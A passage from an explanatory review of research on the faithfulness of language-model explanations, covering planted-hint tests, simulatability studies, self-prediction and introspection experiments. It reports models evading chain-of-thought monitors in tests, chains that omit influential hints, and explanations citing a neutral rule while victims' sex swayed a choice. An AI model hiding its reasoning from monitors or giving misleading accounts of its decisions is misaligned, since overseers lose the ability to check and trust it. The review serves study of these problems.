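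This protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought could be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and that its evidence of Astra evading monitors came largely from tests that instructed it to. The trend appears to have continued, as a later model evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the OpenAI model card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and colleagues at OpenAI link the problem to two abilities, solving problems without a chain of thought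 and controlling what the chain contains. They found that better base models and some architecture changes strengthen the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can strengthen the second. They expect chains to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

### What an omitted hint cannot show

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as false. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose chains of thought left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then looked for other signs that these chains of thought had influenced the answers.

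One test replaced the whole chain of reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had influenced it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains in many settings, and for up to 60% in one. Another test trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable chains contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

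Zaman and Srivastava also separated the effect of the hint itself from the effect of the reasoning it produced. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a probability of 0.10 when there is no hint. If the researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning, the probability might rise to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. If they leave out the hint but insert the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it, the probability might rise to 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25. They found an indirect effect of the professor hint in all three models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The arguments in the reasoning helped change the answer, but a reader couldn't see why the model had produced them.

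*Thought Branches* (2025) lists several ways a hint could affect a model's answer. The hint might cause an obvious mistake, change how the model first frames the question, or affect how it weighs the evidence at the end. It might also slightly bias many sentences, in which case there may be no particular step where it took effect. The paper proposes restarting the chain of thought from different points and comparing the answers to find where the hint matters.

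Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and $k = 16$ samples, gemma-3-4b-it scored close to 0.9. The researchers interpret the increase with $k$ as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each chain has only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will do so about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A user who reads one chain would still find no mention of the hint nine times out of ten. Extra samples hardly raised the small models' scores for the other two kinds of hint, which put the answer in a data tag or marked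 it with black squares.

The model used to detect whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. If those rates held throughout, the errors would nearly cancel in the overall totals, but many individual labels would be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same conclusions when they repeated the dots and forgetting tests on chains containing none of the hint's words.

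### Predicting a model's next answer

Hint tests check for one known cause. A more general test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, a property called simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and found the strongest evidence so far that models' explanations contain information about their decisions.

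Researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and explained them. The researchers then took a similar case from the same dataset, usually differing in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once knowing only its original answer and again after reading its explanation. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

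The score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$ are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. The explanations have removed 30% of the errors. A score of 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

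All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. Scores rose with size in the Qwen family, but larger or stronger models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, well below the much smaller Gemma model.

A perfect score was unattainable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The model's actual score was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

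The score also depends on which model is predicting. Without explanations, the predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced that to 12% to 20%. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, started with higher accuracy and gained only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 to 12 for the others. Their normalized gains were also smaller, at about 24%. Stronger predictors can work out from the case itself some of the information that weaker ones get from the explanation.

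### Explanations borrowed from another model

To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family. The table shows the resulting NSG in percent.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
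|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But borrowed explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so the predictors mostly learned how a capable model would reason about such a case. This knowledge is much like the general theories that Nisbett and Wilson's observers used.

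An example shows what the remaining part may contain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers increased both her education and her time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's new answer when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

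Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as privileged access. A model's reading of its own chain of thought can't be the only source of the advantage, because the Gemma models don't write one and GPT-5.2 still had an advantage with reasoning turned off. However, the borrowed explanations came from other models explaining their own answers, not the first model's. A stricter comparison would let an outside model study many of the first model's decisions before explaining one of them. The outside model might learn that GPT-5.2 gives weight to time at the company without any access to GPT-5.2's internal states.

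### Explanations that misled every predictor

In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The measure includes cases whether or not the predictors were right beforehand, so they would probably have got some of these wrong anyway.

In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the same principle still meant going straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The sex of the victims had affected at least one of the decisions, though GPT-5.2 had explained its choice with a neutral rule. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

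Explanations of such moral dilemmas were the least useful overall, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for explanations of diabetes predictions. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so the predictors would have done better without its explanations. A model's good average score is therefore weak evidence that its explanations of sensitive decisions are useful.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly had trouble explaining how they used the details most relevant to the task. In the breast cancer cases, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. In the income predictions, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, so the misleading explanations do not mean that models generally conceal prejudice.

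They also argue that planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because stronger models are less easily swayed. If a hint never changes a model's answer, the model has no influence to disclose in its explanation. Young's results suggest that hints still change the answers of many open-weight models.

### Why other simulation studies disagree

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) changed the wording of general-knowledge questions in controlled ways. "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?", or the new question might add a relevant fact. Explanations helped both people and language models predict model behavior, though the size of the gain depended on the type of change and the strength of the predictor. Post-hoc explanations raised the weaker predictor model's accuracy by an average of 31.5 percentage points and the stronger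 one's by 15.6. Chains of thought helped about as much, with gains of 30.2 and 14.9 points.

These gains look much larger than Mayne and colleagues' 4 to 11 points, but the baselines differed. On the questions with added facts, the weaker model started at 40.5% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random yes-or-no guesses. The predictors could apparently leave questions unanswered, so part of the gain may come from explanations leading them to answer more often.

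The format of the explanation mattered much more in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later study by the same researchers (Hong and Roth, 2026). Small models answered a question about a passage of text, and GPT-5 mini predicted how they would answer another question about the same passage. Some explanations came from the models, and others came from a separate method that altered parts of the passage to find which ones most affected the answer. A template put that method's results into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often GPT-5 mini's prediction exactly matched the model's answer.

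| Explanation | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

An influential sentence identified by experiment helped the predictor much more than the model's own post-hoc explanation did. Rewriting the influential text in smoother prose removed most of the benefit, presumably because the rewriter dropped details the predictor could have used.

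The best format differed across the three studies. The two formats did about equally well on the general-knowledge questions, but chains of thought did much better on the passages. In Mayne and colleagues' tests on Qwen 3 models, ordinary explanations did better than chains of thought.

The tasks probably explain much of this. A medical decision depends on how the model weighs a few known details, and a short explanation can list the ones that mattered. The chain of thought in those tests is about five times as long, which makes the important details harder to pick out. When the next question is about a different part of the passage, a chain of thought may help more because it shows how the model reads. In one case, the predictor first predicted that the model would give a founding date for an Office of Eastern Medicine. The model had noted in its chain of thought that the passage mentioned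 an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one. After reading this, the predictor correctly predicted that the model would say there was no answer.

A chain like that can help by giving information about the passage as well as the model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's chains to predict the other models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself. The advantage of a model's own explanation is larger here than Mayne and colleagues found, but much of the useful information is again not specific to one model.

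### Asking a model to change its own answer

A model can also explain a decision by showing what would reverse it. If it classifies "a dull film" as a negative review, it might change "dull" to "gripping". This is a counterfactual self-explanation. Researchers can test it by giving the edited text back to the model and checking whether its answer changes.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, using film reviews and pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model had to judge. They told the models to edit as little as possible. Besides counting how often the answer changed, they measured how close the new text was to the original and what fraction of the edits fell on words people had marked as important.

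Each doubling in model size went with an increase of 12 percentage points in how often the edit changed the answer, and larger models also edited more of the words that people had marked. These gains do not necessarily reflect better insight into how the models reached their own answers. Most competent models would reclassify a review after "dull" became "gripping", so a model could pass using general knowledge of reviews. Kalyvas and colleagues did not test whether another model's edits would work equally well.

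They did test different prompts. In one, the model first identified the reasons for its answer and then edited those parts, which is close to what inverse reasoning asks a model to do. The edits became smaller and matched the human markings more closely, but they changed the model's answer less often, so the explanations were less faithful. Keeping the original answer and the edit request in the same conversation gave the highest rate of changed answers in 12 of 20 settings.

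Young found almost no effect of size, and Mayne and colleagues found one only in some model families. The effect may be stronger here partly because the smallest models had about a billion parameters, while Young's smallest had 7 billion. Very small models also did poorly in Mayne and colleagues' tests, so size may matter mainly until a model can do the task and follow the instructions reliably. The tests also require different skills, since mentioning a professor is much easier than finding an edit that reverses a decision.

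### Whether prediction shows how the model reasoned

Researchers disagree about what a gain in prediction means. Mayne and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related answers. Hong and Roth treat it as a measure of usefulness, which an explanation might have even if it does not describe the model's actual process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also distinguishes usefulness from faithfulness and plausibility.

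The separation is easier to defend because a useful explanation can describe the wrong process, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 shows. Someone who believed that the model carries the 1 would correctly predict that it answers 96 to 37 + 59, and so would someone who knew about the rough estimate and the table of last digits. NSG could not distinguish these accounts, and if the predictor could already do the sum, neither explanation would improve its predictions.

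Wrong answers would reveal more about the process than correct ones. Answering 105 to 36 + 59 would fit a method that gets the last digit right but estimates the total poorly, while forgetting to carry the 1 would give 85. A prediction test can reject a false account only if it includes questions on which the false and true accounts lead to different answers. For example, GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures seemed to hold until the researchers swapped the men and the women.

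## Experiments where the correct self-report is known

Changing a question can show that a model's stated reason is wrong without revealing the real one. To measure how accurate a self-report is, researchers need to know the right answer beforehand. Some train a model so that a particular fact is true of it, while others measure a fact that is already true of it, and then they ask the model about that fact.

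The model must also be unable to guess the fact. In a 2025 experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" into two groups according to a model's own activations. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label others. It often succeeded, which they took as evidence of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated the test with simple classifiers that saw only the numbers representing each word before any processing. In one version of the task, these classifiers matched or beat the model. In another, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to define the groups, so the groups no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label. This suggests that the model could have worked out the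 original labels by reading the sentences, even though those labels came from its activations.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a model can predict its own answers. They asked the model hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of its output would be if it were asked to complete a sentence about the summits of "Mount ___". In a separate conversation, they gave it the sentence itself. If it continued with "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". Other questions asked whether the answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour wealth. The model had to make its predictions without writing a chain of thought.

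Before any further training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of prompt not in the training examples.

A model could improve this way just by learning the patterns in the examples, which an outsider could also do. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour and compared the two models' predictions.

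| Model whose answers they predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Although GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, it predicted Llama much worse than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples would probably not have closed the gap. The advantage of self-prediction almost disappeared for the older GPT-3.5, at 0.8 percentage points.

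In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet without any hypothetical questions. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If the model had only memorised a description of its habits, its predictions should have kept matching the old answers.

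These results fit privileged access, but Binder and colleagues suggest a modest mechanism, self-simulation, in which earlier layers work out the answer, "Fuji", and later layers extract its second letter. Another model would have worked out a different answer, so the model does have an advantage in predicting itself. But it need not represent anything about itself to do so. Similarly, a person asked how she would finish a sentence can finish it silently and report the result.

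The failures also fit this explanation. Models could not beat the simple rule at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. A network can't compose a whole story in one forward pass. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o trained on the same record. Users would have more reason to ask about that tendency than about the second letter of a word.

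### Reasons chosen at random

Predicting an answer does not explain it. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues came closer to testing whether models can report their reasons. They fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as taking risks, and found that the models then described themselves accordingly. However, the models may have already learned to associate such behaviour with such descriptions from their original training text. A model trained to write insecure code might call its code insecure because people describe similar code that way.

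Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by choosing the reasons at random. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights between −100 and 100, and the agent preferred the option with the higher score:

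$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$, and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and 40 for natural light, and two condos differ only in these attributes. The first has values of 0.9 for height and 0.5 for light, so it scores −54 + 20 = −34. The second has values of 0.3 and 0.2, so it scores −18 + 8 = −10. Macbeth therefore chooses the condo with the lower ceiling and less light, the opposite of what common sense would suggest.

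Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent. The 5,000 examples included the option the agent chose but not the agent's weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each agent, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much weight the models gave each attribute. The estimated weights correlated with the assigned weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had largely worked.

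In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a choice as the agent, but to state only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They did this ten times per agent and averaged the replies. The model couldn't look back at its earlier choices to infer its reasons, because those choices were in other conversations. The researchers compared the replies with the recovered weights instead of the assigned ones, because an accurate self-report describes what the model does, even if it learned the assigned weights imperfectly.

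| Correlation between reported and recovered weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never shown the choices | .10 | −.01 |
| After learning from the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After training in accurate reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Weights nobody had trained, before reporting training | .46 | .40 |
| Weights nobody had trained, after reporting training | .71 | .70 |

The original models' guesses had almost no relation to the weights, so common sense can't explain the .54 and .50. For the next row, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half the agents as examples of good reports and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The models had learned to choose on behalf of the agents in each test half, but had not been given correct reports about them.

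These correlations leave room for large errors. A correlation of .54 means the reported and recovered weights share about 29% of their variation, and .74 means about 55%. A correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported half of every weight would still get a correlation of 1. Still, Plunkett and colleagues say that the highest correlation anyone has found for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

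The last two rows come from 100 new agents with new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models had not been trained to use particular weights for these decisions, so they relied on their existing ideas about what each agent would like. Training the models to report the artificial weights also made them more accurate at reporting the weights they used here, which suggests that the training taught something more general than a list of weights.

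This transfer is harder to interpret than the main result. Ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would like are widely shared, so another model might guess the weights quite well, and the experiment did not test whether one could. The earlier tests guarded against this by using random weights. The rise from .46 to .71 could reflect better access to the model's own preferences, or partly reflect practice at turning ordinary judgments into numbers between −100 and 100.

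### Stored facts and live decisions

Plunkett and colleagues did not claim to have shown introspection. They point out that training a model to choose in a certain way may incidentally train it to describe that way of choosing. The model could store "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" as a fact, much like the capital of France, and recall it when asked. The test did not require the model to observe a decision as it happened, and the model made no decisions in the conversations where it reported the weights.

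A stored fact can show how the model usually chooses, but it may not explain an unusual decision. If a misleading phrase in one advertisement made the model pick the wrong condo, its stored description of Macbeth would still mention ceilings. Concept injection, which changes a model's activations at a chosen moment, comes closer to testing live monitoring.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied how accurate reports develop by training open Qwen3 models on the choices of 100 characters and testing them repeatedly during training. At an early checkpoint, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated with the assigned weights at .82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. By a later checkpoint, these correlations were .92 and .83, although the training included no reports. Smaller models learned to choose almost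 as well but never became good at reporting. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the models' reports correlated somewhat negatively with their choices.

A model that learns to choose therefore does not automatically learn to describe how it chooses accurately. Atkinson and colleagues propose that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference early enough in the network for the layers that produce descriptions to use it. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers gave much better reports than training all of them.

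They also tested whether choices and reports depend on the same stored preferences. They added a small set of trainable weights for one new character at a time, then measured how much each part of the weights mattered for choosing and for reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns are the same, their average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. In the accurate models, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In the others, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49.

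This is some evidence that accurate reports use the information behind the choices, not a separately learned description. But all the accurate models started from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate models from the earlier one, so the similarity might partly reflect the extra training. Two processes can also use the same stored preference without either monitoring the other.

Singh and colleagues would require such monitoring before calling a report introspective. The model must have a representation about another of its representations, such as one that marks an answer as a guess. They note that a model that labels a film review as positive also reads its own hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. By their standard, self-simulation gives privileged access without introspection. They acknowledge that the researchers they criticise mostly use "introspection" in a weaker,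 functional sense.

### The dispute over temperature

Part of the disagreement is about what introspection means. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. The paper applies this definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

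In one example from Comșa and Shanahan, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan do not count this description as introspection, because the model was probably imitating how human writers describe their work.

They accept the second, in which Gemini estimated its own sampling temperature, the setting for randomness. The network gives every possible next token a score $z$, and the system converts the scores to probabilities with the temperature $T$:

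$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model is choosing between two candidates for the next token and their scores differ by 1, it picks the more likely one 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 66% of the time at 1.5. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text, and eventually errors. When asked directly about its temperature, Gemini usually replied that it had none. With more guidance, it could judge from its own text whether the temperature was high or low. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct judgment as minimal introspection, because the temperature shaped the text and the text led to the report.

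Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with a comparison. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but he learned about the fever the same way anyone else in the room could. Song and colleagues would therefore count a process as introspection only if no outsider could match its reliability without spending more computation, though it doesn't have to be perfect.

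They tested the temperature example with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models at settings from 0 to 2. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), and then said whether its temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence and others for a crazy one. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

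Song and colleagues then gave the prompts and sentences to other models. The model that wrote a sentence judged its own temperature no better than the outside models did. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) summarises this as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature, but Song and colleagues report that neither the writers nor the outside models did better than chance. The experiment shows that the models' temperature reports were unreliable. It is weaker evidence about whether writers and outside models would do equally well on a version of the task that some of them could do.

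Experiments on temperature are also unlikely to reveal privileged access. The system applies temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network's only evidence of the temperature is the sampled tokens, which everyone can see. The network's one possible advantage is that it can compute how probable each token was under its own scores, which another model could only approximate.

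### Judgments about grammar

An earlier study from the same group tested a fact that does lie inside the network. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured the probability that a model gave to each of two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The difference is the model's actual preference:

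$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it preferred one reply to the other. If the model uses its own probabilities when it replies, this preference should match the probabilities it assigns to the sentences more closely than it matches another model's.

However, a model is always most similar to itself, so its replies would match its own probabilities best even if it had no access to them when replying. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore included among their 21 open models versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. If a model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another version's, the agreement came from similarity rather than access.

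The models' replies were mostly correct, so they had understood the questions. But the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded .25, and once the analysis accounted for similarity between models, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. The result was the same when the models had to choose the likelier next word, even in random strings of words, where general knowledge of English couldn't help. A language model apparently draws on different knowledge when it states a view of a sentence than when it writes.

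This raises a problem for the comparison by Binder and colleagues. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models differ in training data, design and size. It would be much harder for Llama to outperform a very similar model trained on the same record. However, the two sets of results do not contradict each other, because Song, Mahowald and Hu did not fine-tune their models, and Binder and colleagues' models also failed before fine-tuning.

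Self-prediction has even more trouble meeting the temperature paper's compute requirement. An outsider who wants to know the second letter of Llama's answer can run Llama on the prompt and look. This takes about as much compute as asking Llama for a prediction and is far more reliable than 48.5%. Binder and colleagues make a similar point when they say that their tasks have no practical use. Song and colleagues still cite that work as evidence of privileged access, so they may not mean their requirement so literally.

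The reported weights have a better chance of meeting it. Plunkett and colleagues needed 50 choices per agent to recover five weights from outside, but only ten requests to collect the reports. An outsider limited to about ten choices would get a poor estimate of five weights. Researchers could calculate from the data whether that estimate would be worse than a correlation of .54 or .74.

### Training a model to explain its own computations

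If models describe themselves badly without practice, developers could train them to do it well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and several other models to answer three kinds of question about Llama 3.1 8B, using measurements from inside that network as the correct answers.

One kind of question was about features, which are directions in the activations that respond to particular inputs. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers inserted the feature into the question in place of a word and trained the model to produce the description. Another kind asked what would happen if they replaced part of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding part for "Rome is the capital of". The last kind asked whether the model's answer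 would change if they removed part of the input, such as a line reading "Hint: B". This uses the planted-hint test for training, so the model learns to predict whether the hint mattered.

Li and colleagues report that the target model explained itself better than other models did on all three kinds. The table gives the results for features. The first score measures agreement with existing descriptions. For the second, a separate model used the description to predict when a new pattern of activations would occur, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the truth, multiplied by 100.

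| Model trained to explain Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement with descriptions | Prediction for new activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No explainer, copies the nearest known description | 58.5 | 38.9 |

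Training clearly helped, since an untrained Llama asked to define the same features scored 40.1 for agreement. But the target did only slightly better than Llama 3 8B, an earlier release of the same model. Song, Mahowald and Hu would expect this pattern from the models' similarity alone.

The larger Llama was at a disadvantage for a different reason. Its activations are longer lists of numbers, so it needed a mapping from the target's activations to its own. Training that mapping first raised its agreement score from 63.9 to 74.1. Much of what Li and colleagues call privileged access may therefore come from the explainer and the target sharing the same internal representations. This advantage is still useful to developers, who could get good explanations from less training data. It does not mean that the model notices its own features while working, because in this task the researchers choose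 the feature and give it to the model.

### Rewarding agreement between words and actions

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require knowing the correct self-report in advance. The researchers ask a model in one conversation how it behaves, observe its behaviour in another, and reward it when the two agree.

They first tried this with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. The model learned from examples to produce flips for every coin. For half of them, it also learned to state the probability. For the other half, it saw only flips, and at first it could imitate these coins without being able to describe them. Self-CTRL then rewarded the stated probability $b$ according to how well it predicted the model's own flips. With $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the reward is

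$$\phi = h\ln b + t\ln(1-b)$$

The model scores highest when the probability it states matches how often it actually produces heads. If it produces seven heads and three tails, stating a probability of 0.7 for heads scores −6.11, compared with −6.93 for 0.5 and −7.65 for 0.9.

Pres and colleagues scored the reports with $R^2$, which is 1 when every stated probability is exact and 0 when the reports are no better than giving the average for every coin. Unlike Plunkett and colleagues' correlations, $R^2$ is lower when reports have the right order but the wrong scale. The score rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins used for this training, and from 0.24 to 0.64 on ten coins the model had never been rewarded for describing. The result on those ten coins is about the same as for a model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins (0.62), though ten coins are a small test.

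They then applied the method to safety rules. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's stated rule was not to respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, but it wrote an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers when a user asked for one. Explanation training removes this contradiction by changing the stated rule to fit the behaviour, so the model reports that it sometimes complies. Behaviour training instead teaches the model to follow its stated rule and refuse.

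After explanation training, another model could predict refusals from the stated rules 92% of the time, up from 36%. After behaviour training, the trained model's failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. Pres and colleagues report no substantial increase in refusals of harmless requests.

### Whether the report or the behaviour changes

The two kinds of training can earn the same reward for opposite reasons. An auditor who wants to find out what a model does needs the report to change and the behaviour to stay put. A developer who trusts the rule wants the reverse. Pres and colleagues also allow a mixture, in which a setting $\lambda$ divides the training between them:

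$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{explanation}}$$

With a mixture, a higher agreement score could mean that the reports changed, the behaviour changed, or both. Even at $\lambda = 0$, where training doesn't reward changes in behaviour, training on reports can affect the answers because both come from the same weights. An auditor would have to repeat the original behaviour tests after training.

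The other experiments deal with this problem in different ways. Binder and colleagues noticed that self-prediction training slightly changed their models' answers, so they scored the predictions against the answers the models gave after training. They also checked that the models had not simply become more predictable. Plunkett and colleagues appear to have recovered the weights from choices made before the reporting training, in which case the .74 and .75 measure how well the new reports agree with the old choices. Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained only a copy to explain it. The target's behaviour therefore can't change, but the copy is explaining the model it was before training, which they concede is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

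What the reward measures also matters. Self-CTRL scores a description by how well it predicts behaviour, so it would not correct Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1. Li and colleagues' questions about replaced activations could show that this account is wrong, since changing the features for the rough total near 92 should alter the answer in ways that the school method does not predict.

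## Evidence from inside the network

Training can make a model's reports more accurate, but most explanations come from models without such training. Researchers can test whether an ordinary explanation draws on the computation it describes by tracing or changing that computation and comparing the result with the model's report.

### The traced sum, step by step

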